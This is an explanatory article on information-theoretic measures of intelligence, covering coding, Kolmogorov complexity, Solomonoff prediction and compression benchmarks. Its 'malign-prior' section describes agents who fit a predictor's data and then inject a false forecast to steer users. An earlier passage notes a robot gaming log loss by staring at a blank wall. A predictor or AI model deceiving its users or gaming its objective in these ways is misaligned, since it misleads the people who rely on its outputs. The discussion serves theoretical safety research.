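# Information-theoretic definitions of general intelligence, and what they say a system should optimise

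## Codes, programs, agents and objectives

Information-theoretic definitions of general intelligence use the mathematics of description and prediction to try to measure how capable a system is. They rely on the fact that anyone who can predict a stream of data can also write it down briefly, by recording only what they failed to predict. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 to work out how efficiently messages can be sent through a channel. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently founded algorithmic information theory, which studies an object through the length of the computer programs that produce it. Solomonoff's universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs when predicting. Some four decades later, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used a similar weighting in a score for machine intelligence, which averages the reward an agent earns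 over all computable environments. Some researchers have also proposed information-theoretic quantities as goals for a machine to pursue, which raises questions that a definition of intelligence doesn't have to answer.

### Code length and prediction

A code assigns a string of bits to each thing one might want to record. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with the probabilities below.

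| Letter | Probability | Matched code | Uniform code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 00 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 01 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 11 |

The uniform code uses 2 bits for every letter. The matched code uses 1 bit for A, 2 for B and 3 for each of the others, so its average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. It is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. It therefore needs no separators between letters, and 0110 can only mean A followed by C.

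No prefix code has a lower average for this source. The floor is the source's entropy,

H(P) = Σ p(x) log2 (1/p(x)),

which here comes to 1.75. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the general result: the best average code length lies between H and H + 1. The stray bit comes from rounding codeword lengths up to whole numbers, and coding long blocks of letters together makes it negligible.

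Codes and probabilities are interchangeable. A codeword of length L takes up a share 2^–L of the available room, and in a prefix code these shares add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). So one can read any prefix code as a set of probabilities, and turn any set of probabilities into a code that uses about –log2 p bits for an event of probability p. The uniform code, for example, corresponds to a forecast that all four letters are equally likely. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence the most important observation of his tutorial, and from there on he ignores codewords and works only with their lengths, which can include fractions of a bit.

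Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each possible next letter in a sequence before that letter arrives. Its log loss is –log2 of the probability it gave to the letter that came, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and infinite for 0. The total log loss over the sequence is the length in bits of the file that a coder using those forecasts would produce.

The forecaster who treats the four letters as equally likely loses 2 bits a letter where 1.75 would do. The excess of 0.25 bits is the KL divergence between the true distribution P and the forecast Q,

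D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log2 (p(x)/q(x)),

and it is positive whenever Q differs from P. That is a statement about averages, but for independent letters the law of large numbers turns it into one about actual files: over a million letters the uniform code will almost certainly waste close to 250,000 bits.

Entropy and KL divergence assume a true distribution P. Log loss can be computed from the forecasts and outcomes alone, so it can be used on English prose, where nobody knows P and it is doubtful that one exists. As Grünwald points out, a person can use a code without believing that the data came from the matching distribution.

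### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy describes a source, not a particular message from it. A source that can emit only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is a long novel. Kolmogorov found the probabilistic definition of information convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but unclear for a single novel, and he wanted a quantity defined for an individual object.

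The first million decimal digits of pi include each digit about equally often, so a code based only on digit frequencies needs log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit, which is about 3.3 million bits in all. A short program can compute the same digits from an infinite series. The only part of the program that grows with the number of digits is the instruction for when to stop, and for a million digits this takes about 30 bits in the standard code for whole numbers that Grünwald and Vitányi use. Shannon remarked that a machine computing pi has zero entropy as a source, but that an engineer may still choose to treat its digits as random.

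The die rolls, by contrast, carry log2 6 bits each, about 2.6 million in total, and almost no record of rolls has a description much shorter than that. There are fewer than 2^m bit strings shorter than m bits, so there are too few short descriptions to cover most of the possible records. If a code is fixed before the rolls, the chance that it saves more than 20 bits on the whole record is less than one in a million.

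The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The definition needs a machine to run the program on, and theorists fix one universal computer, the reference machine, for the purpose. In practice one can think of this as choosing a programming language. The choice looks as if it could change everything, and the invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

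|K_A(x) – K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof works by putting a Java-to-LISP compiler in front of the shortest Java program for x. This gives a LISP description of x, and the added length depends on the compiler, not on x. The same argument works from LISP to Java.

The theorem's usefulness depends on the size of x. If c were 100,000 bits, a change of language would alter the complexity of the million die rolls by less than 4 per cent. The program for pi might well be shorter than c, in which case the theorem barely constrains its complexity. Grünwald lists this as one of two reasons why the ideal theory is impractical, since on small samples the theorem guarantees little and the preferred hypothesis may depend on details of a language's syntax. The choice of machine matters most for simple strings, which are also the strings that a preference for short programs weights most heavily.

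His other reason is that nobody can compute K. Suppose some program could. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, find the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits, and print it. If that longer program is shorter than a billion bits, it describes the string in fewer bits than the string's shortest description, which is a contradiction. One can still approach K from above by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and noting the length of the shortest so far that has printed x and halted. This upper bound can only fall, but in general nobody can tell when it has reached K, because a shorter program may still be running. An ordinary file compressor also gives an upper bound, once one adds the length of the decompressor. Any figure for the "complexity" of a real file is such a bound and may be far too high.

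*Information vs Dimension* (2024) states that the entropy of a source with computable probabilities equals the expected Kolmogorov complexity of its outputs, up to an additive constant. In Grünwald and Vitányi's version, the gap may be as large as the complexity of the distribution. For example, a source that always emits the same patternless string of a million bits has zero entropy, but its output has a complexity of about a million bits, because describing the source requires describing the string.

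### Minimum description length

Statisticians get round the uncomputability by giving up general-purpose languages. They choose a narrower family of descriptions, such as polynomials or coins of unknown bias, in which they can find the shortest one. This is the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. In its simplest form it tells the statistician to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

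L(H) + L(D|H),

the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data D with its help.

One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 bits in which about one bit in five is a 1. The table gives code lengths for four hypotheses about the sequence, using his simple code for parameters, which uses about 13 bits to encode any count between 0 and 10,000.

| Hypothesis | Bits for hypothesis | Bits for data | Total |
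|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | about 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Coin that gives a 1 one time in five | 13 | 7,219 | 7,232 |
| Chain in which each bit depends on the previous ten | 13,600 | somewhat under 7,219 | over 13,600 |
| The sequence itself, copied out | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The biased coin gives a much shorter total description. The chain fits the data slightly better, as a model with 1,024 adjustable numbers always will, but stating those numbers takes more bits than the better fit saves. This is how MDL guards against overfitting, in which a flexible model matches the accidents of a sample as well as its regularities.

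The second term of the sum has an agreed form, –log2 P(D|H), the log loss of the hypothesis on the data, but the first does not. A hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another, and Grünwald concedes that the procedure is then "in danger of becoming arbitrary". For many families of models, any code fixed in advance will lead to the right hypothesis given enough data, but how much is enough depends on the code. Later forms of MDL replace the two parts with a single code for the whole family, which removes some of the arbitrariness. Grünwald defends the preference for simplicity as a strategy for inference that can work even when the world is complicated, and does not claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

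The same difficulty arises with modern neural networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) applies two-part codes to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The hypothesis is the set of weights, and the prior over weights determines how many bits each setting takes to encode, and therefore which regularities the objective favours. The paper proves that there are universal two-part codes, whose best total length on any dataset is at most a fixed constant longer than any rival's. This is the same kind of guarantee as the invariance theorem's, and it is also weak when there is little data.

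### Agents and environments

For systems that act rather than only forecast, researchers use the agent-environment loop of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe it as an exchange of symbols. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. This produces a history of the form o1 r1 a1 o2 r2 a2 and so on. Formally, the agent is just its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action given the whole history so far. The environment is the same kind of rule for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't depend on what is inside the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing keys.

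Their illustration is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half of the rounds, while guessing none or guessing two would each win a quarter. If both coins land heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 per cent of rounds, and an agent that learns from its history will switch to guessing two.

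The game also shows that an agent's log loss can get worse without reducing its reward. Suppose the coins are fair but the agent believes that each lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Its forecasts for none, one and two heads are then 16, 48 and 36 per cent, while the true probabilities are 25, 50 and 25 per cent. This error raises its average log loss by about 0.06 bits a round. The agent loses no money by it, because it still thinks one head is the most likely result, so it makes the same guess as an agent with perfect forecasts and wins just as often.

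Adding up rewards over time also requires deciding how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in each cycle. After 100 cycles the first is ahead by 90 to 36; after 1,000 the second is ahead by 936 to 900. The usual method is to multiply a reward's value by a discount factor, a number below 1, for each cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent in effect looks about 20 cycles ahead. A discount factor can be used to rank the two agents, but the ranking depends on the judgement of whoever chose the factor.

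Discounted total reward is an example of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or history, higher for the preferred ones. A utility function need not involve a reward signal. Someone playing the coin game, for instance, might rank histories by their longest run of correct guesses and ignore the money.

### Measures and optimisation targets

Definitions of intelligence raise the questions of how capable a system is and what it should optimise. An optimisation target is a quantity that a system works to make as small as possible. For a thermostat, this is the gap between the temperature reading and a setting that somebody has chosen, such as 20 degrees. Reading a thermometer isn't enough to work out what that setting should be.

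Legg and Hutter deliberately separate the agent from its goals. They informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the environment sets the goals by determining when rewards arrive. They considered building a goal into the agent but decided against it because that would tie each agent to a single goal. They accept that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. A high score is evidence that an agent can achieve whatever the environment rewards, but whether that is worth achieving depends on the person who wrote the environment.

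Log loss can serve as both a measure and an objective for a pure forecaster. Its expected value is lowest when the forecasts equal the true probabilities, so training a forecaster to reduce log loss also trains it to be accurate, as long as it cannot influence the data. A robot that tries to reduce the log loss on its own camera feed can also do so by pointing the camera at a blank wall, which is easy to predict. Whether an information measure of intelligence is also a good objective therefore seems to depend partly on whether the system acts.

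It is not even clear whether a system should maximise or minimise Kolmogorov complexity. A machine built to maximise the complexity of its output could do little better than roll dice and print the results, and one built to minimise it could print a row of zeros.

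## Solomonoff's universal predictor

Solomonoff's predictor uses every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. It needs no knowledge of the source, and its total error stays below a fixed limit for any source whose probabilities a program can compute. The proof relies on the link between log loss and file length.

### From forecasts to files and back

Rounding each codeword up to whole bits can waste a lot of space. If a forecaster gives 99 per cent probability to the letter that comes next, that letter ideally needs only 0.0145 bits, but no codeword is shorter than 1 bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1.

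A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. A coder using these forecasts starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Each day it divides the current interval in proportion to the forecast, with rain at the lower end, and keeps the part that matches that day's weather.

| Day | Weather | Forecast for that weather | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
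| 1 | rain | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | rain | 2/3 | 0 to 1/3 |
| 3 | dry | 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/3 |

The last interval has width 1/12, which is the product of the three forecasts. The coder picks a binary fraction with enough digits that adding more could not take it outside the interval. The digits 0100 are enough, because every number that begins this way lies between 1/4 and 5/16. The message is therefore 4 bits long, compared with the forecaster's log loss of log2 12, or 3.58 bits. Rounding adds at most 2 bits in total, however long the message is.

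A receiver who knows the number of days can decode the message by running the same forecaster. The first forecast assigns rain the interval from 0 to 1/2, so 0100 means rain on day one. The receiver gives this result to the forecaster, gets the next forecast, and repeats the process for the remaining days. A language model can compress files in the same way.

The record takes four bits, one more than writing it out plainly, because the forecaster predicted day three badly. Ten rainy days in a row have a probability of 1/11 under Laplace's rule, so they also take four bits.

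A compressor can also be used as a forecaster. Suppose it compresses a weather record followed by "rain" to 1,000 bits, and the same record followed by "dry" to 1,003. If we assign each record a probability proportional to 2^–L, where L is the length of its compressed file in bits, rain is eight times as likely as dry. This is a shortcut for the exact method, which adds up 2^–L over all the full-length records that continue with rain, and does the same for dry. With the exact method, the log loss on any record is at most the length of its compressed file, by the Kraft inequality.

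### Weighting every program

Laplace's rule only counts rainy days, so it cannot detect that rain falls every Sunday. Another rule could detect weekly patterns but miss monthly ones. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed a prior based on the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, print a given sequence. The paper contained few rigorous results, and Solomonoff published his main theorem about the method in 1978.

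Imagine feeding the reference machine with coin tosses instead of a program that somebody wrote. The chance of tossing a particular program of L bits is 2^–L. The universal prior M(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^–|p|, summed over programs p whose output begins with x.

Here |p| counts only the bits that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). The predictor discards the programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest, giving shorter programs more weight. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes this as combining Epicurus' advice to keep every explanation that fits with Occam's preference for simple ones.

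Suppose that a toy machine has only three programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 16/64 | 1111111… |
| B | 4 bits | 4/64 | 1101101… |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1100000… |

The data begin 11, which all three programs predicted. For the third bit, A has 16 of the 21 remaining units of weight, so the forecast is a 76 per cent chance of a 1. A 0 arrives and eliminates A. B now has four fifths of the weight, so the forecast for the fourth bit is an 80 per cent chance of a 1. Another 0 arrives and eliminates B, leaving only C, and the predictor then forecasts every later bit correctly and with certainty.

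The predictor lost log2 (21/5) = 2.07 bits on the third symbol and log2 5 = 2.32 bits on the fourth. The total is log2 21 = 4.39 bits, because C began with 1/21 of the total weight. On a machine with many more programs, C's share could be as small as 1/64, and the loss could rise to 6 bits but no further. The predictor's total loss on a sequence never exceeds the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

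Programs can also represent random sources. A program that copies the remaining coin tosses to its output represents a fair coin, and a slightly longer one can convert them into the tosses of a biased coin. One can therefore also write the universal prior as a weighted average of probability distributions, in which a distribution μ has a weight of about 2^–K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities.

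### Programs that fall silent

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. If the toy machine also has a 4-bit program D that prints 11 and then nothing, the programs whose output starts with 11 have a total weight of 25 units. A has 16 and prints a 1 next, B and C together have 5 and print a 0, and D has 4 and prints neither. The forecast is therefore 64 per cent for a 1 and 20 per cent for a 0, which leaves 16 per cent unassigned. Mathematicians call a function like M a semimeasure because the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than 1.

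*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that programs like D cannot be deleted in advance, because no algorithm can determine which programs go on producing predictions. A program that seems to have stopped may only be slow. Solomonoff instead divides each forecast by the sum of the forecasts, which gives 76 and 24 per cent here.

Wyeth and Hutter discuss two readings of the missing 16 per cent. It could be the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent would mean death. It could also reflect ignorance, in which case the probability of a 1 lies anywhere from 64 to 80 per cent. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an actual chance of death. A forecaster can ignore the question by rescaling the probabilities, but an agent has to decide how much value to assign to a history that ends.

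### The convergence theorem

Suppose that some source μ with computable probabilities generates a sequence of bits. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for a 1 and the true one, and square it. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives a limit for the expected total of these squares over any length of sequence:

½ ln (1/w) ≈ ½ K(μ) ln 2 ≈ 0.35 K(μ),

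where w is the weight of μ in the rescaled prior. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 347. The predictor can therefore expect to be off by more than 10 percentage points at most about 35,000 times, even if the sequence goes on forever. The theorem doesn't say when those errors will come.

The proof starts from a property called dominance. The universal prior is a sum of positive terms, and one of them is w × μ(x), so

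M(x) ≥ w μ(x)

for every string x. Taking logarithms, the predictor's log loss on x exceeds that of someone who knew μ all along by at most log2 (1/w), or about K(μ) bits. This holds after ten symbols or ten billion.

The rest of the proof turns extra log loss into squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the forecast is z, then

2(y – z)² ≤ y ln (y/z) + (1 – y) ln ((1 – y)/(1 – z)).

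The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the two forecasts, in nats. The expected sum of these divergences over the sequence is the expected extra log loss, which is at most K(μ) ln 2 nats. Halving this bound gives Solomonoff's constant. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* (Hutter, 2001) extends the result to any finite alphabet. Hutter's bound is twice as large because he sums the squared errors over all symbols, which counts each error twice when the alphabet is binary.

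Dominance holds for any list of hypotheses with positive weights, whether or not they are programs, as long as the true one is on the list. Using programs makes the list very long. Hutter considers it a weak assumption that the true source is on it, because in his view all valid physical theories are computable. Laplace's rule spreads its weight over a continuous range of possible biases, and its extra log loss has no such fixed limit. The loss grows by about half a bit every time the amount of data doubles.

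The guarantee is weaker when K(μ) is large. Solomonoff imagines asking the system many questions about algebra until it makes few errors, then switching to linguistics, where its errors jump. The theorem allows this because a source that covers both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra.

K(μ) also depends on the reference machine. Solomonoff sees this as an opportunity, because a researcher can build useful concepts into the machine, so that programs using them become shorter and the predictor needs less data. Hutter wants a prior that doesn't depend on the researcher. He argues that, for natural machines, the constant in the invariance theorem is of "reasonable size", and suggests that even 2^30 might count as reasonable. With a constant of 2^30 bits, the bound would allow a total squared error of about 370 million, so it isn't useful with less than a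 few hundred million bits of data. The choice of machine can do more harm to an agent such as AIXI, because its early mistakes may be impossible to undo.

### Why no program can do the job

Suppose a program p reads any string of bits and predicts the next one. A second program can start with the empty string and repeat one step forever: run p on the bits printed so far, then print the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and p gets every bit of it wrong. If p gives probabilities, the second program can print whichever bit p gives the lower probability, and p will do no better than a coin toss.

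It follows that Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable. If a program could compute its forecasts, the sequence of opposites would be computable too, and by the convergence theorem the predictor would have to become nearly certain of the correct bits. As with K, running more programs for longer gives better bounds on M(x), though here they are lower bounds. But a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, and in general nobody can tell how far off the estimated ratio is at any stage. In practice, Solomonoff advises looking for the set of programs with the largest total weight that can be found in the time available.

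For any computable predictor p, a program only slightly longer than p can print a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what p predicts, so every short predictor fails on some simple sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses this to prove that powerful predictors must be complex. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Any computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant. This bound is close to the best possible, since Legg also constructs such a predictor with about n + 2 log2 n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits, and most of its length stores the number of those programs that keep printing forever.

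A simple predictor can still cope with some complex data. One that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million patternless bits followed by endless zeros. Legg's theorem concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. He also shows that, for any given system of mathematical axioms, nobody can prove that a particular predictor has this ability beyond a certain level. He puts that level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

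The sequences responsible for these results are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. Any sequence that needs a complex predictor is therefore beyond practical computation. The short predictor is also impractical, because after seeing 50 bits it has to run every program of up to 50 bits for 2^51 steps each.

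Researchers have looked for versions they can run. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed the Speed Prior, which also penalises computing time. Data that would take more than about n steps to produce, even by the fastest method, get a total probability of only 1/n. This makes a computable prediction strategy possible, but it assumes that the world can be computed quickly. Another approach is to generate training data by running random programs. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) develops some theory for this, and cites earlier work showing that a sequence model trained on the output of a universal machine fed with random bits approximates Solomonoff's predictor.

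### Log loss as an objective

The convergence theorem gives a further reason to use log loss as the objective for a system that only predicts. The universal predictor's extra log loss has a fixed limit, which also limits its extra loss under other ways of scoring forecasts. Hutter considers someone who always takes the action that looks best according to the forecasts and loses between 0 and 1 each time. If they would lose L in total using the true probabilities, they can expect to lose at most (√L + √(2 ln (1/w)))² using the predictor's. For a source of 1,000 bits and an L of one million, that is at most about 1,076,000, or 7.6 per cent more than L.

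Hutter gives the example of a weather forecast that somebody uses to choose between an umbrella and sunglasses. The theorem applies only if the choice has no effect on the weather. Log loss also weights every prediction equally, so it doesn't distinguish a mistake about tomorrow's drizzle from one about an incoming missile.

### The malign-prior argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a blog post that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that some of its programs contain agents who would manipulate its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument with further examples. The setting in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* shows why anyone would want to manipulate a predictor. A person spends a year in a sealed room thinking about a question, then records an answer. People outside don't want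 to wait, so they use the predictor to predict the answer and act on the prediction.

A short program can specify a universe with simple laws and run it for a very long time. Life may evolve in some of these universes, including agents who plan ahead. These agents might work out that their own universe is simple enough to carry weight in the universal prior, and that people elsewhere might use that prior to make important decisions. They could then try to control whatever part of their universe the program prints as its output. They would make the output match the data until a crucial moment, then produce a false prediction that leads the users to act as the agents want.

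For this to work, the manipulated program has to outweigh the honest one. The honest program must describe the laws of physics and pick out one sensor from everything in the universe, which takes many bits. The manipulated program doesn't need to contain the sensor's location, because the agents work out which sequences people are likely to use for important decisions. Christiano thought it plausible that such programs start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the relevant weight, a penalty of only 20 to 30 bits.

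Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the manipulated one is 980, and both have fitted the data so far. The manipulated program then has 2^20 times the weight, so it almost entirely determines the prediction. If that prediction is false, the predictor loses about 20 bits, the manipulated program is eliminated, and the honest one determines later predictions. The convergence theorem still holds, since it allows about 1,000 bits of extra loss. The theorem limits how often such programs can mislead anyone, but a single false answer from the sealed room could be enough. Nobody knows how long the two programs are, and nobody can find out by running the prior, because it is incomputable.

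One objection is that the agents cannot see the output, because nothing inside their universe shows which events the program prints or whether a given event is printed as a 0 or a 1. Christiano replied that they could try many possible channels at once, and that a strategy they adopt with a probability of 1 per cent adds only 7 bits to the length of the description. This is persuasive for one guess, but the agents need to make several, and each adds more bits.

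The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a second objection, that the agents would have to understand the prior well enough to control it, using far less computation than it takes to run it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because the same problem almost always has faster and slower algorithms. This reply is strongest for computable approximations of the prior. No program can run the exact prior, so in that case the agents have to rely on general reasoning about which hypotheses would dominate.

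Others have questioned whether this would count as manipulation at all. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he used to think that the universal prior was correct. If it gave serious weight to the hypothesis that the predictor is in a simulation whose controllers will interfere, then people should too. He has since partly changed his mind. His earlier view requires people to accept program length on a particular machine as the right measure of plausibility, and someone who doubts that has no reason to accept the conclusion.

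A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that the problem belongs more to decision theory than to prediction. The agents gain only if users act on the false forecast, so they have no reason to try if users would refuse to act on it. But to follow this policy, users would need a way to tell a manipulated forecast from an honest one, and the predictor outputs only a probability.

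## Compression as a measure of real systems

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but anyone can run an ordinary compressor, and some researchers treat the size of the file it produces as a measure of intelligence. They argue that a compressor can shorten data only by exploiting regularities, and that finding the harder ones takes intelligence. In English text, the easy ones include common letters and stock phrases. A harder one is the link between the clues in a detective story and the name of the murderer. The compression must be lossless, meaning that the decompressor restores the original exactly. Otherwise a program could produce a smaller file by leaving out whatever it predicted badly.

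### The Hutter Prize

Since 2006 Marcus Hutter has funded the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress part of Wikipedia. The current file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of one version of the English edition, and an ordinary zip program reduces it to about 300 MB. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* explains that the organisers chose Wikipedia because it covers most of what people know, so the best possible compressor of it would have to be very smart. In their FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the organisers write that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures".

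An entry has to beat the record by at least 1 per cent and earns 5,000 euros for each per cent of improvement. Vladimir Ivanov holds the record with a program dated 24 July 2026, whose total size is 100,424,672 bytes, or about 0.80 bits for each byte of text. He took 8.1 million bytes off a record that was five days old, about as much as all the earlier winners on this file had together taken off the 2019 baseline of 116.7 million.

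The total includes the decompressor, because otherwise an entrant could hide the whole of enwik9 inside it and submit an empty compressed file. The score is therefore a two-part code of the kind that MDL uses, in which the program serves as the hypothesis. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* points out that memorising the text only moves it from one part to the other, and its bytes count in either place. The entry that Ivanov beat, *cmix-obias*, contains a small neural component that its author trained in advance, with 23,002 bytes of weights. Those bytes also count, so the component is only worth including if it shortens the rest by more than that.

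The rule also excludes large language models. A new winner needs a total below about 99.4 MB, so a decompressor with 100 MB of weights would lose even if it predicted every character perfectly. At two bytes per weight, a winning model must have fewer than 50 million weights. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that if adding a terabyte to a model saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, the total shrinks only when there are more than about 800 terabytes of text to compress. The contest also limits entrants to roughly one processor core, 10 GB of memory and 50 hours. The essay concludes that the contest is sound in theory but has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

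A neural network's weights don't have to be stored with the compressed text if the decompressor learns them as it runs. The compressor and decompressor start with the same untrained network and update it in the same way after each piece of text. Fabrice Bellard's program nncp does this. A version with 56 million weights beat cmix, on which recent prize entries build, but it needed a graphics processor, which the prize doesn't allow.

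*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes to stop counting program size and to score entrants on Wikipedia edits that nobody has made yet, so that they cannot have memorised them. Entrants would also receive the current champion's forecasts, and only improvements on those would earn anything. This would let large models compete, but it would measure something else, because information built into a system beforehand, even by training on the whole internet, would no longer count against its score.

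### Language models as compressors

Developers pretrain a language model by adjusting its weights to reduce its log loss on the next token, which is a word or part of a word. With an arithmetic coder, this log loss becomes the length of a compressed file, so pretraining minimises code length directly, if one leaves out the cost of the weights. To compare models that divide text into different tokens, researchers divide the total log loss by the size of the text:

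bits per byte = –Σ log2 p(t_k | t_1, …, t_{k–1}) / number of bytes.

A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible bytes scores 8 bits per byte. *Parameter Golf* describes a 2026 contest in which OpenAI supplied a baseline model that scored 1.2244. Within six weeks, contestants reached 1.0565 on the same hardware and data.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used the predictions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla reduced patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced recordings of speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC, a format designed for audio.

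The result reverses when the compressed size includes the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so the compressed version of a 1 GB dataset is more than 140 times as large as the original. The model saves about 15 bytes more than PNG for every 100 bytes of image data, so it would need over 900 GB of images to make up for its own size. The weights should count when measuring how much structure a system found in one file, because they contain what it learned elsewhere, but there is less reason to count them when measuring what the trained system can do now.

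Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how many bits per character each of about 30 public language models needed to compress recent text about general knowledge, code and mathematics. They compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks in the same areas. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about –0.95.

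This is good evidence that code length tracks what benchmarks measure, at least for models of this type, but weaker evidence that compression makes them capable. The models differ in size and training data, and a larger model or more and better data could improve both compression and benchmark scores. The comparison also covers only one family of methods. Ivanov's program compresses Wikipedia to 0.80 bits per byte, fewer than many language models need, but it would not be expected to pass a mathematics exam.

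### What reinforcement learning adds

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, using a reward that isn't based on code length. Suppose that when people write "17 × 24 =" online, 70 per cent of them continue with 408, which is correct, and 30 per cent with one particular wrong number. A model minimises its average log loss, at 0.88 bits, by giving these answers probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. A model rewarded for correct arithmetic might instead learn to give 408 a probability of 99 per cent and the wrong number 1 per cent. It would then be better at arithmetic, but it would compress what people write less well, because its average log loss on that text would rise to 2.0 bits.

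Developers have to choose to reward correct answers. The text doesn't determine that choice, because the same pretrained model could equally well learn to reproduce common mistakes. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained forecasts, measured as a KL divergence. The penalty is in bits, but developers also have to choose how many bits a unit of reward is worth. Code length on human text would rank the two models in this example in the wrong order for anyone who wants a calculator, so it is a less reliable guide to models that have had a lot of this training.

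### Solving puzzles by shortening them

In the results so far, the ability to compress came from large amounts of data or from years of engineering. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) tested whether minimising description length can produce useful behaviour with almost no data. Their system, CompressARC, works on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must produce the output for one more input.

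Liao and Gu imagine a program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, which it may fill in any way at all. They expect the shortest such program to fill it in correctly, because a wrong answer would need extra instructions. A search through all programs would take far too long, so they fix a template. The program draws random numbers and passes them through a small neural network, which gives a probability for each colour in each cell. Two parts of the program then cost bits:

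- the choice of random numbers, which can carry information about the puzzle. This costs roughly the KL divergence between the distribution the system learns for them and a standard bell curve.
- the corrections that turn the network's forecasts into the grids in the puzzle. This costs the network's log loss on those grids.

CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle to reduce these quantities. The log loss doesn't include the missing grid, so CompressARC takes the network's prediction for that grid as its answer.

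CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the easier training puzzles, with about 20 minutes and two guesses per puzzle. Its network has 76,000 weights and was trained only on the puzzle it was solving. A standard image network trained with the same restriction solved 0.75 per cent. OpenAI's o3, which was trained on text from across the internet, had already scored 87.5 per cent on a similar set in 2024.

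One puzzle requires colouring boxes according to their position in the grid. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had copied the lines between the boxes. By step 350 it had most of the colours right, though it still coloured over the lines. The network receives its random numbers in 18 groups, and by the end 14 of these carried no information. The other four held the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is roughly how a person would state the rule.

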